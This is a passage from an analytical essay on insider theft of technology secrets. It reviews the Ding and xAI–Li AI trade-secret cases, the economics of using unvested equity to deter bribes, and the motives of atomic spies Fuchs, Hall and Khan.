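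Ding mostly resembles the entitled independent. He copied material from his own area of work and seems to have acted alone. In his slides, he wrote that "we" had developed Google's platform, as though it were partly his to reuse. The larger plan to build a competing platform fits the ambitious leader, and in January 2023 Yuan asked him which core people he could bring to the team. But there is no sign that anyone else at Google helped him steal, though the intern who scanned his badge did help hide his absence. Like the espionage studies, the 48 cases include only people who were caught.

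### The verdict and the partial acquittal

On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts, one of trade-secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of files. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Judge Vince Chhabria had let the espionage charges go to trial over Ding's objection that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria said the statute does not require such involvement, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors had to show that Ding knew or intended, when he stole the trade secrets, that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body connected with it.

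After the verdict, Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial. Chhabria refused on 29 June but left the question of intent to benefit China for a later decision, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The government had charged thefts that ended in April 2023, but its evidence of dealings with state bodies came from the following autumn. At a hearing earlier that month, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

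Prosecutors argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had formed his plan to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022, when the uploads began. They also pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer and was plainly seeking state support. In their view, the uploads and the download were parts of one continuing crime involving the same secrets and the same goal.

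The second argument would have closed the gap in time, but Chhabria told prosecutors that they had not argued at trial that the December download was itself a theft of trade secrets. He regarded the theft as complete in April, which is consistent with the indictment, where all fourteen counts fall between June 2022 and 17 April 2023. Ding's lawyer said that the government could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial.

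On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts and upheld his convictions on the seven theft counts. According to Mint, the order found too little evidence for a rational jury to conclude that Ding "knew or intended" during the uploads that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), conclude from the ruling in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of such an intention.

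The public record supports Chhabria's ruling on the narrow question. In the spring of 2023 Ding was pitching to private investment firms, and the documented approaches to state-owned companies came months later. The government's claim about May 2022 requires the jury to infer what Ding planned then from what he did later. But the ruling does not establish that Ding never wanted to help the Chinese state. Motives can change after the act, and someone who took files to advance his career might later find that state-linked organisations were his most promising customers.

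### A sentence of just under a year

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). The defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria imposed 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release.

The sentence was low for seven convictions that each carried up to ten years, but above the standard range of zero to six months. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the financial loss caused or intended. According to MLex (2026), the defence argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding intended any. It cited Chhabria's earlier finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground. His failure as a founder therefore helped him at sentencing,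 as it had against the espionage charges.

Chhabria thought the range did not fully reflect the seriousness of Ding's conduct, according to NDTV Profit. He called the theft systematic and brazen and said Ding knew very well what he was doing. This is compatible with "disorganized and feeble", since a person can copy files methodically for a year and still have no workable plan for them. The defence had pointed out that Ding was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, faced possible removal from the United States and would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company. Chhabria still considered a sentence without prison too light, partly because it would not deter others.

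He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint and NDTV Profit, which both draw on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, report a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

### Sanctions and the appeal

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the measures may freeze their American assets and restrict their banking. The department relied on a law from early 2023 against the theft of American trade secrets, apparently the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which the president signed on 5 January 2023.

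The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets on or after that date, which it did not have to prove to a jury. MiraclePlus denied ever investing in Zhisuan and said that the sanctions came without warning. According to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. Both accounts could be true if the affiliate never paid, or if MiraclePlus does not count an affiliate's investment as its own, but neither explanation has been confirmed.

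China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal on the espionage counts. If it wins, the appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without another trial, and Ding could face a new sentence.

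## High pay, rival offers and unvested shares in the xAI case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was already rich from his shares when, according to xAI, he copied its secrets and left for OpenAI. Linwei Ding, by contrast, was still looking for investors when he copied Google's files. xAI's allegations have not gone to trial, but the case can help show how the money motive changes when an insider is already a millionaire and competitors are offering him a legal way to earn more.

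### What xAI alleges

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, and earned a doctorate in computer science from Stanford the same year. He helped develop and train Grok, xAI's AI model, and had access to components across all the company's technology. According to the account of his departure in xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company had paid him partly in shares and options, and in the summer of 2025 it arranged a sale of some of the shares. He received more than $4.7 million on 23 July and, after persuading xAI to arrange a second sale, another $2.2 million on 25 July.

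xAI alleges that on 25 July Li also copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. It says he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on 28 July. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate that he had returned all company material. He was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August.

xAI found the copying on 11 August, 17 days after the alleged upload, during a routine review of logs from its security software. It wrote to Li that day, and he met the company's lawyers on 14 and 15 August with a criminal defence lawyer beside him. xAI says that he admitted taking the files and covering his tracks, both aloud and in a handwritten statement. He then agreed to let experts copy his devices and accounts. According to xAI, he left out the password to the most important account, which he had changed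 on the day of its letter, and his lawyers replied that he did not remember it. The company sued him on 28 August.

xAI's first complaint described the files only in general terms, as AI technologies better than those in ChatGPT. In its later suit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that Li had uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal iCloud and GitHub accounts, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of posts by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Source code and training methods are algorithmic secrets. xAI also counts model weights among its secrets, but it did not specifically accuse Li of taking them. As the plaintiff, xAI said the stolen material could save a competitor billions of dollars, but it gave no calculation for that estimate.

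### Li's response and the restraining order

Li has said little in public. He did not respond to a request for comment for The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that at a hearing on 2 September 2025, his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order but argued that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself.

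Li had reason to fear prosecution. According to his own filings, as summarised by Beck Reed Riden, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and took phones, computers and notebooks. The authorities told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. An innocent person in that position would also be wise to say nothing, so his silence is not evidence of guilt. The handwritten statement could matter much more, but the public description of it comes from xAI, which is suing him.

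Judge Rita Lin signed the order that day, though the court record still uses its draft title, US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Li had to hand over his devices and accounts within three business days, for a period of up to 14 days, so that experts could find and delete xAI's material. He also had to list every place he had kept it. The order barred him from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that the material was gone. If he refused to comply with some of the terms because of his right against self-incrimination, he had to say which ones by the next day.

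The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless extended. Lin found enough evidence to justify temporary measures, but xAI would have to meet a higher standard at trial. xAI's case against Li was still pending in February 2026, according to Mint, and no public report of a judgment against him or of criminal charges appears to have followed.

### The suit against OpenAI

xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached eight employees and encouraged some of them to steal. OpenAI replied that it had offered Li a job on 28 July, that he had accepted by 1 August and that it later withdrew the offer. xAI says that he accepted before resigning on 28 July. The difference matters for motive because, on OpenAI's dates, the alleged copying came three days before there was a formal offer, although the two sides could already have been negotiating.

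Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that, in her view, xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight people who had moved there at around the same time. xAI had alleged that several employees talked to the same recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, while they were downloading files. It did not allege that OpenAI had received the files or made Li's job depend on them.

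xAI's success against Li also weakened this second case. Because the restraining order kept him out of OpenAI and the company withdrew its offer, he never started work there, so xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used his files through him.

In March xAI added allegations that OpenAI had asked Li about his past work. Lin dismissed the suit again on 15 June, this time without permission to amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, she considered such questions a routine part of hiring and wrote that treating them otherwise could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about previous jobs. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal. Neither dismissal decided whether Li had taken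 anything.

On 13 July xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs the same day. Three days earlier, Apple had sued OpenAI over similar claims about former Apple staff. OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

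### What a bribe has to compete with

In 2025 some offers to AI researchers reached nine figures, paid over several years, according to The San Francisco Standard. Few people receive such offers, and the full amount may depend on staying for years and on the share price. Still, anyone able to attract even a tenth of that could legally make $10 million or more from what they know.

Share sales have also let staff turn their holdings into cash. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI staff had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. xAI's staff gained a public market for their shares in 2026, when SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February and listed its own shares in June at $135 each. SpaceX's shares rose to about $225 within days and were trading at around $148 in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon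 Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*. A holding worth $1 million at the listing price would have reached about $1.67 million before falling to about $1.1 million.

A company that wants to know how a competitor trains its models can often hire someone who does that work. The new employee may not hand over trade secrets, but can lawfully bring general skill, including a sense of which research directions are likely to fail. The company also gets years of the employee's work, and neither side risks prison. A briber would have to match what the insider could gain legally by changing jobs, and pay extra for the risk.

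But hiring an insider cannot replace every kind of theft. No one can memorize a whole codebase or a set of model weights, so a buyer who needs exact copies must get the files. A buyer may also want the insider to stay in their job and keep reporting on new work. And a foreign government may be unable to openly hire someone who does not want to move there, or whose departure would attract attention.

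A job offer can also give someone a reason to steal, because a new employee may worry about justifying a large salary and files from the old job would help. This could explain why an engineer would take code without being paid for it, but in Li's case it is only a guess. xAI emphasises that he allegedly copied the files on the day he received the second payment. The timing does not show that he wanted money, since the payment was his own money from a sale that xAI had arranged, but it may be better evidence of what he still had to lose.

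### Unvested shares as a bond

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler considered the similar problem of how a government could stop police officers and other enforcers from taking bribes in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). They proposed that each enforcer post a bond on taking the job, collect interest on it while employed and get it back on retirement, but lose it if dismissed for corruption. Paying someone more than they could earn elsewhere has a similar effect, because dismissal ends the extra pay.

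Unvested shares work in much the same way. Granted shares vest, or become the employee's own, over time, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. Suppose an engineer receives $8 million of shares, a quarter of which vest at the end of each year. A buyer offers her a bribe that she will receive only if her employer doesn't catch her. If it does, it dismisses her and she loses her unvested shares. She cares only about money and could find an equally good job the next day.

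Let *p* be the chance that she is caught, *F* the value of the unvested shares and *B* the bribe. She expects to lose *p* × *F* and to gain (1 − *p*) × *B*, so the bribe is worth taking only if:

*B* > *p* × *F* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The bribe must be worth more than a third of her unvested shares if she has a one in four chance of being caught, and more than their full value if the chance is even.

| Years completed | Unvested shares | Bribe needed if *p* = 1/4 | Bribe needed if *p* = 1/2 |
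|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8m | $2.67m | $8m |
| 1 | $6m | $2m | $6m |
| 2 | $4m | $1.33m | $4m |
| 3 | $2m | $0.67m | $2m |
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

These numbers are invented, and the real calculation would be more complicated. For example, if the buyer pays in advance and she keeps the money even when caught, the first figure in the third column falls from $2.67 million to $2 million. But the table shows that better detection can matter as much as a bigger grant. It also shows that the most senior person may have the smallest bond, if the company has not granted new shares to replace those that vested. Many companies make such "refresher" grants to keep staff, which also renew the bond.

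Vested shares can still give an employee some reason to protect her employer's secrets while she holds them, because giving valuable secrets to a competitor may make her shares worth less. At a private company, she may also need her employer's help to find a buyer, as Li did, which gives her a reason to stay on good terms with it. Once she sells, neither reason applies. If the company goes public, the second reason disappears when any restrictions on early sales end, because she can then sell without the company's help.

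Unvested shares do almost nothing to deter theft by an engineer who has already decided to leave, because she loses them by resigning whether or not she steals. Li had worked at xAI for about 17 months. If his shares vested evenly over four years, he would have given up nearly two-thirds of them by resigning, though his actual schedule may have been different. According to xAI, he copied the files three days before he resigned, when he may no longer have expected to keep his unvested shares.

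A competitor can replace what a recruit gives up with shares of its own. These can also deter theft if the recruit believes the new employer would dismiss a thief. OpenAI's withdrawal of Li's offer shows that someone accused of stealing can lose the next job as well as the last one. Shares from a company that secretly welcomed the files would not have this deterrent effect.

### Dismissal, injunctions, damages and forfeiture

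An employer can dismiss only someone who still works there, and xAI discovered the alleged copying ten days after Li's last day. The threat of dismissal is also weaker when other companies are eager to hire the employee, although an accusation of theft may deter many of them.

In many US states, employers can ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to join a competitor for some time. California generally makes these agreements void. Its courts also reject "inevitable disclosure", the theory that someone who takes a similar job will inevitably use what they learned in the old one. Beck Reed Riden explain that accepting this theory would in effect restore non-competes. An xAI engineer can therefore join OpenAI the day after leaving, and to win a trade secret claim, xAI must show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used its secrets.

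The ban makes it harder for an employer to keep its secrets, but it may also remove a reason to steal them. A researcher who can legally take his skills to a better-paid job has less need to sell them in secret. The ban's overall effect on insider theft is uncertain, because it also leads to more lawful moves and more opportunities to take files along.

A court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, faster than it can hold a trial. The order against Li came five days after xAI sued and, for a time, affected his career much as a non-compete would. Unlike a non-compete, it rested on evidence of copied files and would end once xAI confirmed that the files had been deleted. xAI therefore had some control over when Li could return to work, which would be a serious burden on him if the accusation proved false.

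An injunction cannot erase what someone remembers reading or recover a copy nobody knows about. In another case, a former Google engineer posted photographs on social media of documents about the company's Pixel phone chips. A Texas judge eventually ordered him to delete the photographs and stop publishing Google's secrets, according to Mint, but people had already had the chance to see the photographs.

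Civil damages could in theory exceed the employer's loss. Under the federal trade-secret law on which xAI sued, a court can award the owner's actual loss and the thief's gain, plus as much as twice that total if the theft was wilful and malicious, which may be why xAI uses those words. But a billion-dollar judgment against an engineer with $7 million is mostly uncollectable, so the threat of damages does not keep growing with the value of what was taken. A rival company could pay much more, but the employer first has to connect it to the theft.

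That is particularly difficult in AI. Beck Reed Riden contrast it with *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars. A start-up run by WeRide's former chief executive demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. An expert said nobody could have developed such a system independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. AI developers release better models so often that a sudden improvement would be much weaker evidence. Even the people who build a model may be unable to trace one of its abilities to a particular piece of code.

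Forfeiture of unvested shares is simpler because the company doesn't have to prove that anyone used the secrets. Taking back vested shares depends on the contract, and the company can recover cash from a sale only if the former employee agrees to repay it or a court orders it. Li's first $7 million was therefore much harder for xAI to take back than an equal amount of unvested shares would have been.

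Mint reports that companies filed about 1,500 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, 20% more than the year before and the most in at least a decade. The increase may reflect more theft, better detection or a greater willingness to sue. Companies are also limiting internal access, which works even when an employee has nothing left to forfeit. At Google, some engineers must do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside phones and computers are not allowed.

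### Can rich employees be bought?

Money arguably cannot tempt highly paid employees, or can do so only in large amounts. An extra million dollars matters less to somebody who has ten million than to somebody who has none, and the richer person usually has more to lose. Criminal penalties add to that loss. If these were the only considerations, a developer could protect itself by paying well.

One weakness in the argument is that an engineer can be worth millions on paper and still be short of cash. The engineer may have borrowed to exercise share options, or bought a house expecting a share sale that never came. When SpaceX's shares fell by about a third from their peak, anyone who had taken out a loan at the peak would still have owed the same amount.

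Others, like many of the people in the Pentagon studies, are not in debt but want more money. Greed has no natural limit because people get used to what they have.

Envy may be more common at AI companies than either debt or greed. If one researcher receives $100 million and the colleague at the next desk receives $2 million for work she considers equally good, she may feel cheated even though she is rich by ordinary standards. A large offer to one person can therefore increase the temptation for many others. This mechanism is plausible but unmeasured and, as with Ames, it belongs partly under ego.

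Small gains can be tempting too. In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as the date of a product launch. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so we cannot compare the possible profit with the person's salary or shares. If the report is right, someone at one of the best-paying companies in the world risked their job for a bet, and no foreign agent or competitor had to make an offer. The person may have seen it as a game, or assumed that nobody would trace an anonymous account to them.

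It is also easy to overestimate how many people with access are rich. A new hire may have no vested shares, and a contractor may never receive any. For those who do have a fortune at stake, high pay probably does more to deter a planned betrayal than an impulsive one. It does the least to deter someone who no longer cares about the money, and some AI staff have given up their equity over a principle.

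## Nuclear scientists who passed on secrets out of conviction

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and neither did it for money. Both were physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Thirty years later the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, for more mixed reasons. All three helped move a transformative technology from one state to another, which few of the spies in the Pentagon's records could have done.

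### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student because he thought the Social Democrats had failed to oppose Hitler effectively. He fled to Britain in 1933 and joined its atomic project during the war. According to a summary of his MI5 file at The National Archives, he volunteered his services to the Russians in 1942, although some historians date this to 1941.

Britain then sent him to the United States. American officials accepted its assurance that he could be trusted and made no inquiries of their own, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In New York he was one of three Britons with complete access to Columbia University's work on gaseous diffusion. Gaseous diffusion separates uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, from the much more common uranium-238. In August 1944 he moved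 to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. He returned to England in 1946 and soon became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's main atomic research centre.

The most valuable secret Fuchs passed on was the design of the plutonium bomb. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but this is too slow for plutonium, in which some atoms split spontaneously and start the chain reaction too early. Scientists at Los Alamos therefore surrounded a ball of plutonium with explosives that squeezed it inwards, a method called implosion. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* that the problem with plutonium was completely new to Soviet scientists, who had no samples to test. Fuchs also supplied data on gaseous diffusion and, in 1948, early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

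Fuchs said in his confession that he believed Russia was building a new world and that he wanted to be part of it. He had divided his mind into two compartments, one for his friends and one for the cause, and called this "controlled schizophrenia". According to the extract in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he at first meant only to tell Moscow that the project existed. The Russians asked for more details and he agreed, beginning mainly with his own work. He considered giving them the plutonium design the worst thing he had done. At Harwell he began to have doubts and hold back some information, and he last handed over material in February or March 1949.

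Fuchs eventually accepted money from the KGB. He told his courier that he took it to prove his loyalty, because he had heard that the Soviets used payments to bind their agents morally. If that is true, a researcher would be wrong to count money among his motives. The payment also fits Burkett's account of how small commitments lead to larger ones, although Fuchs understood the technique and accepted it.

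American codebreakers exposed Fuchs by decrypting wartime Soviet cables about a source whose movements matched his. Neither government wanted to reveal that it could read the cables, so MI5 needed a confession. Its interrogator, James Skardon, repeatedly led Fuchs to believe that he could keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs said that his conscience had reawakened and that he wanted to spare his friends at Harwell from suspicion. After his release he told KGB officers nearly the opposite, that bourgeois ideas had misled him for a while and he had since corrected himself. He had good reason to please each audience, so neither account is conclusive evidence of why he stopped spying.

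On 1 March 1950, after a trial lasting an hour and a half, a judge sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison. Fuchs had pleaded guilty to breaking the Official Secrets Act, which carried a maximum sentence of 14 years, although Time magazine later described the crime as treason. He left prison in 1959 and went to East Germany.

### Theodore Hall

Hall was an 18-year-old Harvard undergraduate when the Manhattan Project recruited him, and he became its youngest physicist. He was a communist who had worked as a labour organiser. In 1944, aged 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to help.

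Late that year Hall met his former Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, in New Mexico and gave him a written description of implosion. Sax took it to a Soviet officer in New York. This account comes from the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, as reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. They concluded that Hall described implosion to the Soviets before Fuchs did. A Soviet cable of May 1945 also credits Hall with information on methods of separating uranium.

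KGB files contain a version of Hall's reasons from the time. In it, he calls the Soviet Union the only country that could be trusted with such a weapon. He adds that since nobody could take it away from other countries, the Soviets should know of it and "stay abreast of the progress of experiments and construction", so that they would not face blackmail at the peace conference.

Hall gave a different emphasis in written statements to Albright and Kunstel in the 1990s. He said that in 1944 he had worried about the dangers of an American monopoly on atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. He said he had in mind only a brief meeting with a Soviet agent, to reveal that the project existed. He did not admit to any specific act of espionage.

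Fear of a monopoly appears in both versions, which makes it more credible as a motive. Special trust in the Soviet Union appears only in the first, and the modest plan only in the second. A Soviet officer reporting to Moscow might have exaggerated a volunteer's loyalty, but Hall, looking back after the Soviet Union had collapsed, had a stronger reason to omit it. A wish to keep Moscow informed of progress also does not fit a plan for one short conversation.

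The decrypted cables also identified Hall, but he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him after the war. Prosecutors could not use the cables in court without revealing that the United States had broken the code, so they never charged him. Hall was living in England when the government published the cables in 1995. The Justice Department was asked in 1997 whether it would act and replied that nothing was imminent. Hall died two years later. The same kind of evidence had led investigators to Fuchs, who went to prison largely because he confessed.

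### Abdul Qadeer Khan

Khan studied metallurgy in the Netherlands and Belgium, and in 1972 joined FDO, an Amsterdam research laboratory owned by the Dutch engineering company VMF-Stork. FDO did contract work for Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded to enrich uranium for power stations. Urenco used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving gas slightly richer in uranium-235 nearer the centre. The same machines, connected in long chains, can enrich uranium enough for a bomb.

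Khan's job took him to Urenco's plant at Almelo, though he worked for another company. In 1974 his employer had him translate German documents on Urenco's newer centrifuges. A colleague, the technician and photographer Frits Veerman, noticed that Khan kept asking for more information and saw sensitive material at Khan's home. Veerman's warnings had little effect, and he lost his job. In 2020 a Dutch authority for whistleblowers recognised that he had been right to speak up.

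FDO moved Khan away from the centrifuge work in 1975, and he left for Pakistan that December. He took knowledge of the designs and of the companies that supplied parts for them, which mattered because Pakistan could not make many of those parts itself.

National loyalty was clearly one of Khan's motives. India had defeated Pakistan in the 1971 war and tested a nuclear device in May 1974. A few months after the test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. In a 1979 letter to the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, he attacked the Americans and the British for presuming to decide who might have nuclear weapons. Like Hall, he objected to a monopoly, but he wanted the weapon for his own country.

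Khan's high opinion of himself also played a part. He sought publicity as the father of the Pakistani bomb, although the rival Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission did much of the work, and the government named his laboratory after him. It is less clear how much ambition motivated him in 1974, before he was famous. Loyalty explains much less about his later career. In 2004 he confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, though he later retracted this. None of those transfers was needed to protect Pakistan from India, and investigators believed that he and his associates profited from them.

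In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. The charge covered letters he had sent to the Netherlands after leaving, asking for secret information, but not the designs he had already taken. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons. It did not find him innocent, and prosecutors did not try him again. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him.

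### How much time did the secrets save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and estimates of how much time spies saved it range from almost none to about three years. When Fuchs was arrested, a chemist who had worked with him thought Fuchs knew enough to advance the Russian timetable by a year, according to The Press' *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950). In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Bruno Pontecorvo, Allan Nunn May and David Greenglass together had advanced it by at least 18 months. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists repeated estimates of about two years. Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* that without the intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did.

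Nobody can reliably divide these figures among individual spies. The committee did not include Hall in its four, and counted Pontecorvo only because he had fled to the Soviet Union and could tell it everything he knew. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that two historians have since identified another spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Reports from several spies could also be worth more together than separately. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, suspected that early intelligence on the bomb was a trap, and a second report of the same design made the first easier to trust.

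The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the spies' reports necessarily saved the Soviets any time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything in them. He accepts that the reports greatly reduced their uncertainty. His point is a useful correction, but checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one. Holloway's estimate of two to three years therefore seems more plausible than zero, although it is a historian's judgement rather than a calculation.

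The time saved also depended on what else the Soviets lacked. In the interview, Holloway describes a project that employed more than 600,000 people by 1951, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Technical problems shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year. Soviet scientists had earlier found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly thought this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If so, it saved about as much time as the lowest American estimate for Fuchs.

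No estimate for Pakistan is as well established as Holloway's. Khan's laboratory opened in July 1976 and enriched its first uranium in 1978. That was very fast for a country with little industry, which suggests that the Dutch designs and list of suppliers saved years of work. But other Pakistani scientists, such as the physicist Ghulam Dastagir Alam, also worked on the centrifuges, and Khan's own claims are a poor guide to how much credit each person deserves. Pakistan was also pursuing plutonium, although France withheld a plant it had agreed to supply. The Dutch designs deserve less credit if the plutonium route would soon have worked anyway.

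### The balance of power as a reason to share secrets

Hall feared that an American nuclear monopoly could lead to global tyranny, according to Lawfare. His argument can be made without reference to communism. A state that alone has a decisive weapon can threaten everyone else without fear of retaliation, but once a rival has it too, each has a reason not to use it. Someone who believes this may conclude that giving the secret to the weaker side makes everybody safer, including the citizens of the country he betrays.

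People who never spied have held the same belief. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, wrote in his memoirs that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued to those in power that the United States should tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, in the hope that a common danger would lead to cooperation. Hall had no authority to act on Bohr's argument himself, even if he fully agreed with it.

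Events did not clearly prove Hall right or wrong. In the 1990s he suggested that without a Soviet bomb, the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. The Federation of American Scientists observed that the West had not been inclined to use its temporary advantage for an attack or for risky expansion. This counts only partly against Hall, because the spies may have shortened the period in which the West had that advantage.

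The Soviet bomb may also have made the Korean War more likely. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev argue that Stalin agreed to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he thought his new weapon would deter the Americans from intervening. If so, giving him the bomb two years sooner may have led to a great many deaths. Even if the secrets saved no time, they could have made Stalin bolder by making him more confident that a bomb was coming.

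Many people can also make the same judgement independently, which makes a leak more likely. Suppose that 1,000 people know a secret, and each has a one in a thousand chance of deciding that the world would be better off if a rival had it. The chance that at least one of them will decide this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse: when anyone in a group can act alone, the outcome depends on the person keenest to act, however wrong that person may be. The numbers in this example are invented, but fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees were Soviet spies, and they still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

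### How conviction differs from the other motives

Divided loyalties were the strongest motive for only a quarter of the American spies Herbig studied, but ideology was by far the most common motive among spies in the Manhattan Project. One likely reason is the severity of the penalties. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for their part in passing on atomic secrets. Few well-informed people would risk execution for money, but someone who thought he was preventing a nuclear war might.

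A believer can also gain even if he is caught, unlike the engineer with unvested shares, who would lose her bribe. Hall's aim was achieved once the description of implosion reached Moscow, and arresting him afterwards could not have undone it. If *V* is how much the insider values the result, *L* is how bad the punishment would be for him and *p* is his chance of being caught, he goes ahead whenever:

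*V* > *p* × *L*

With a one in four chance of being caught, the scientist would accept a punishment he considers up to four times as bad as the result of passing on the secrets is good.

Fuchs and Hall both accepted the risk of punishment, but neither is a clear example of someone calmly accepting the punishment itself. Fuchs confessed while he still expected to stay at Harwell, and Hall protected himself by admitting nothing. Each had also found a way to see his act as less than betrayal. Fortune (2023) notes that the atomic spies could say they were only helping a wartime ally. When Haakon Chevalier put that argument to his friend J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, Oppenheimer replied that passing on secrets would still be treason.

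Employers lose several of their usual warnings when a spy acts out of conviction. Fuchs and Hall both offered their help unasked, so their colleagues had no recruiter's approach to notice or report. An unpaid spy also has no unexplained income. Their politics could have served as a warning, but many talented scientists of the time sympathised with the Soviet Union, and excluding all of them would have deprived the Manhattan Project of people it needed.

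Convictions can also weaken, which gives an employer an opportunity it would not have with someone motivated by greed. Fuchs said most of the English people he knew before joining the project were left-wing, and that at Harwell he came to admire colleagues of all kinds. His doubts grew during those years. He may have exaggerated the change for his interrogator, but he began withholding information before anyone confronted him.

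### Limits of the comparison with AI

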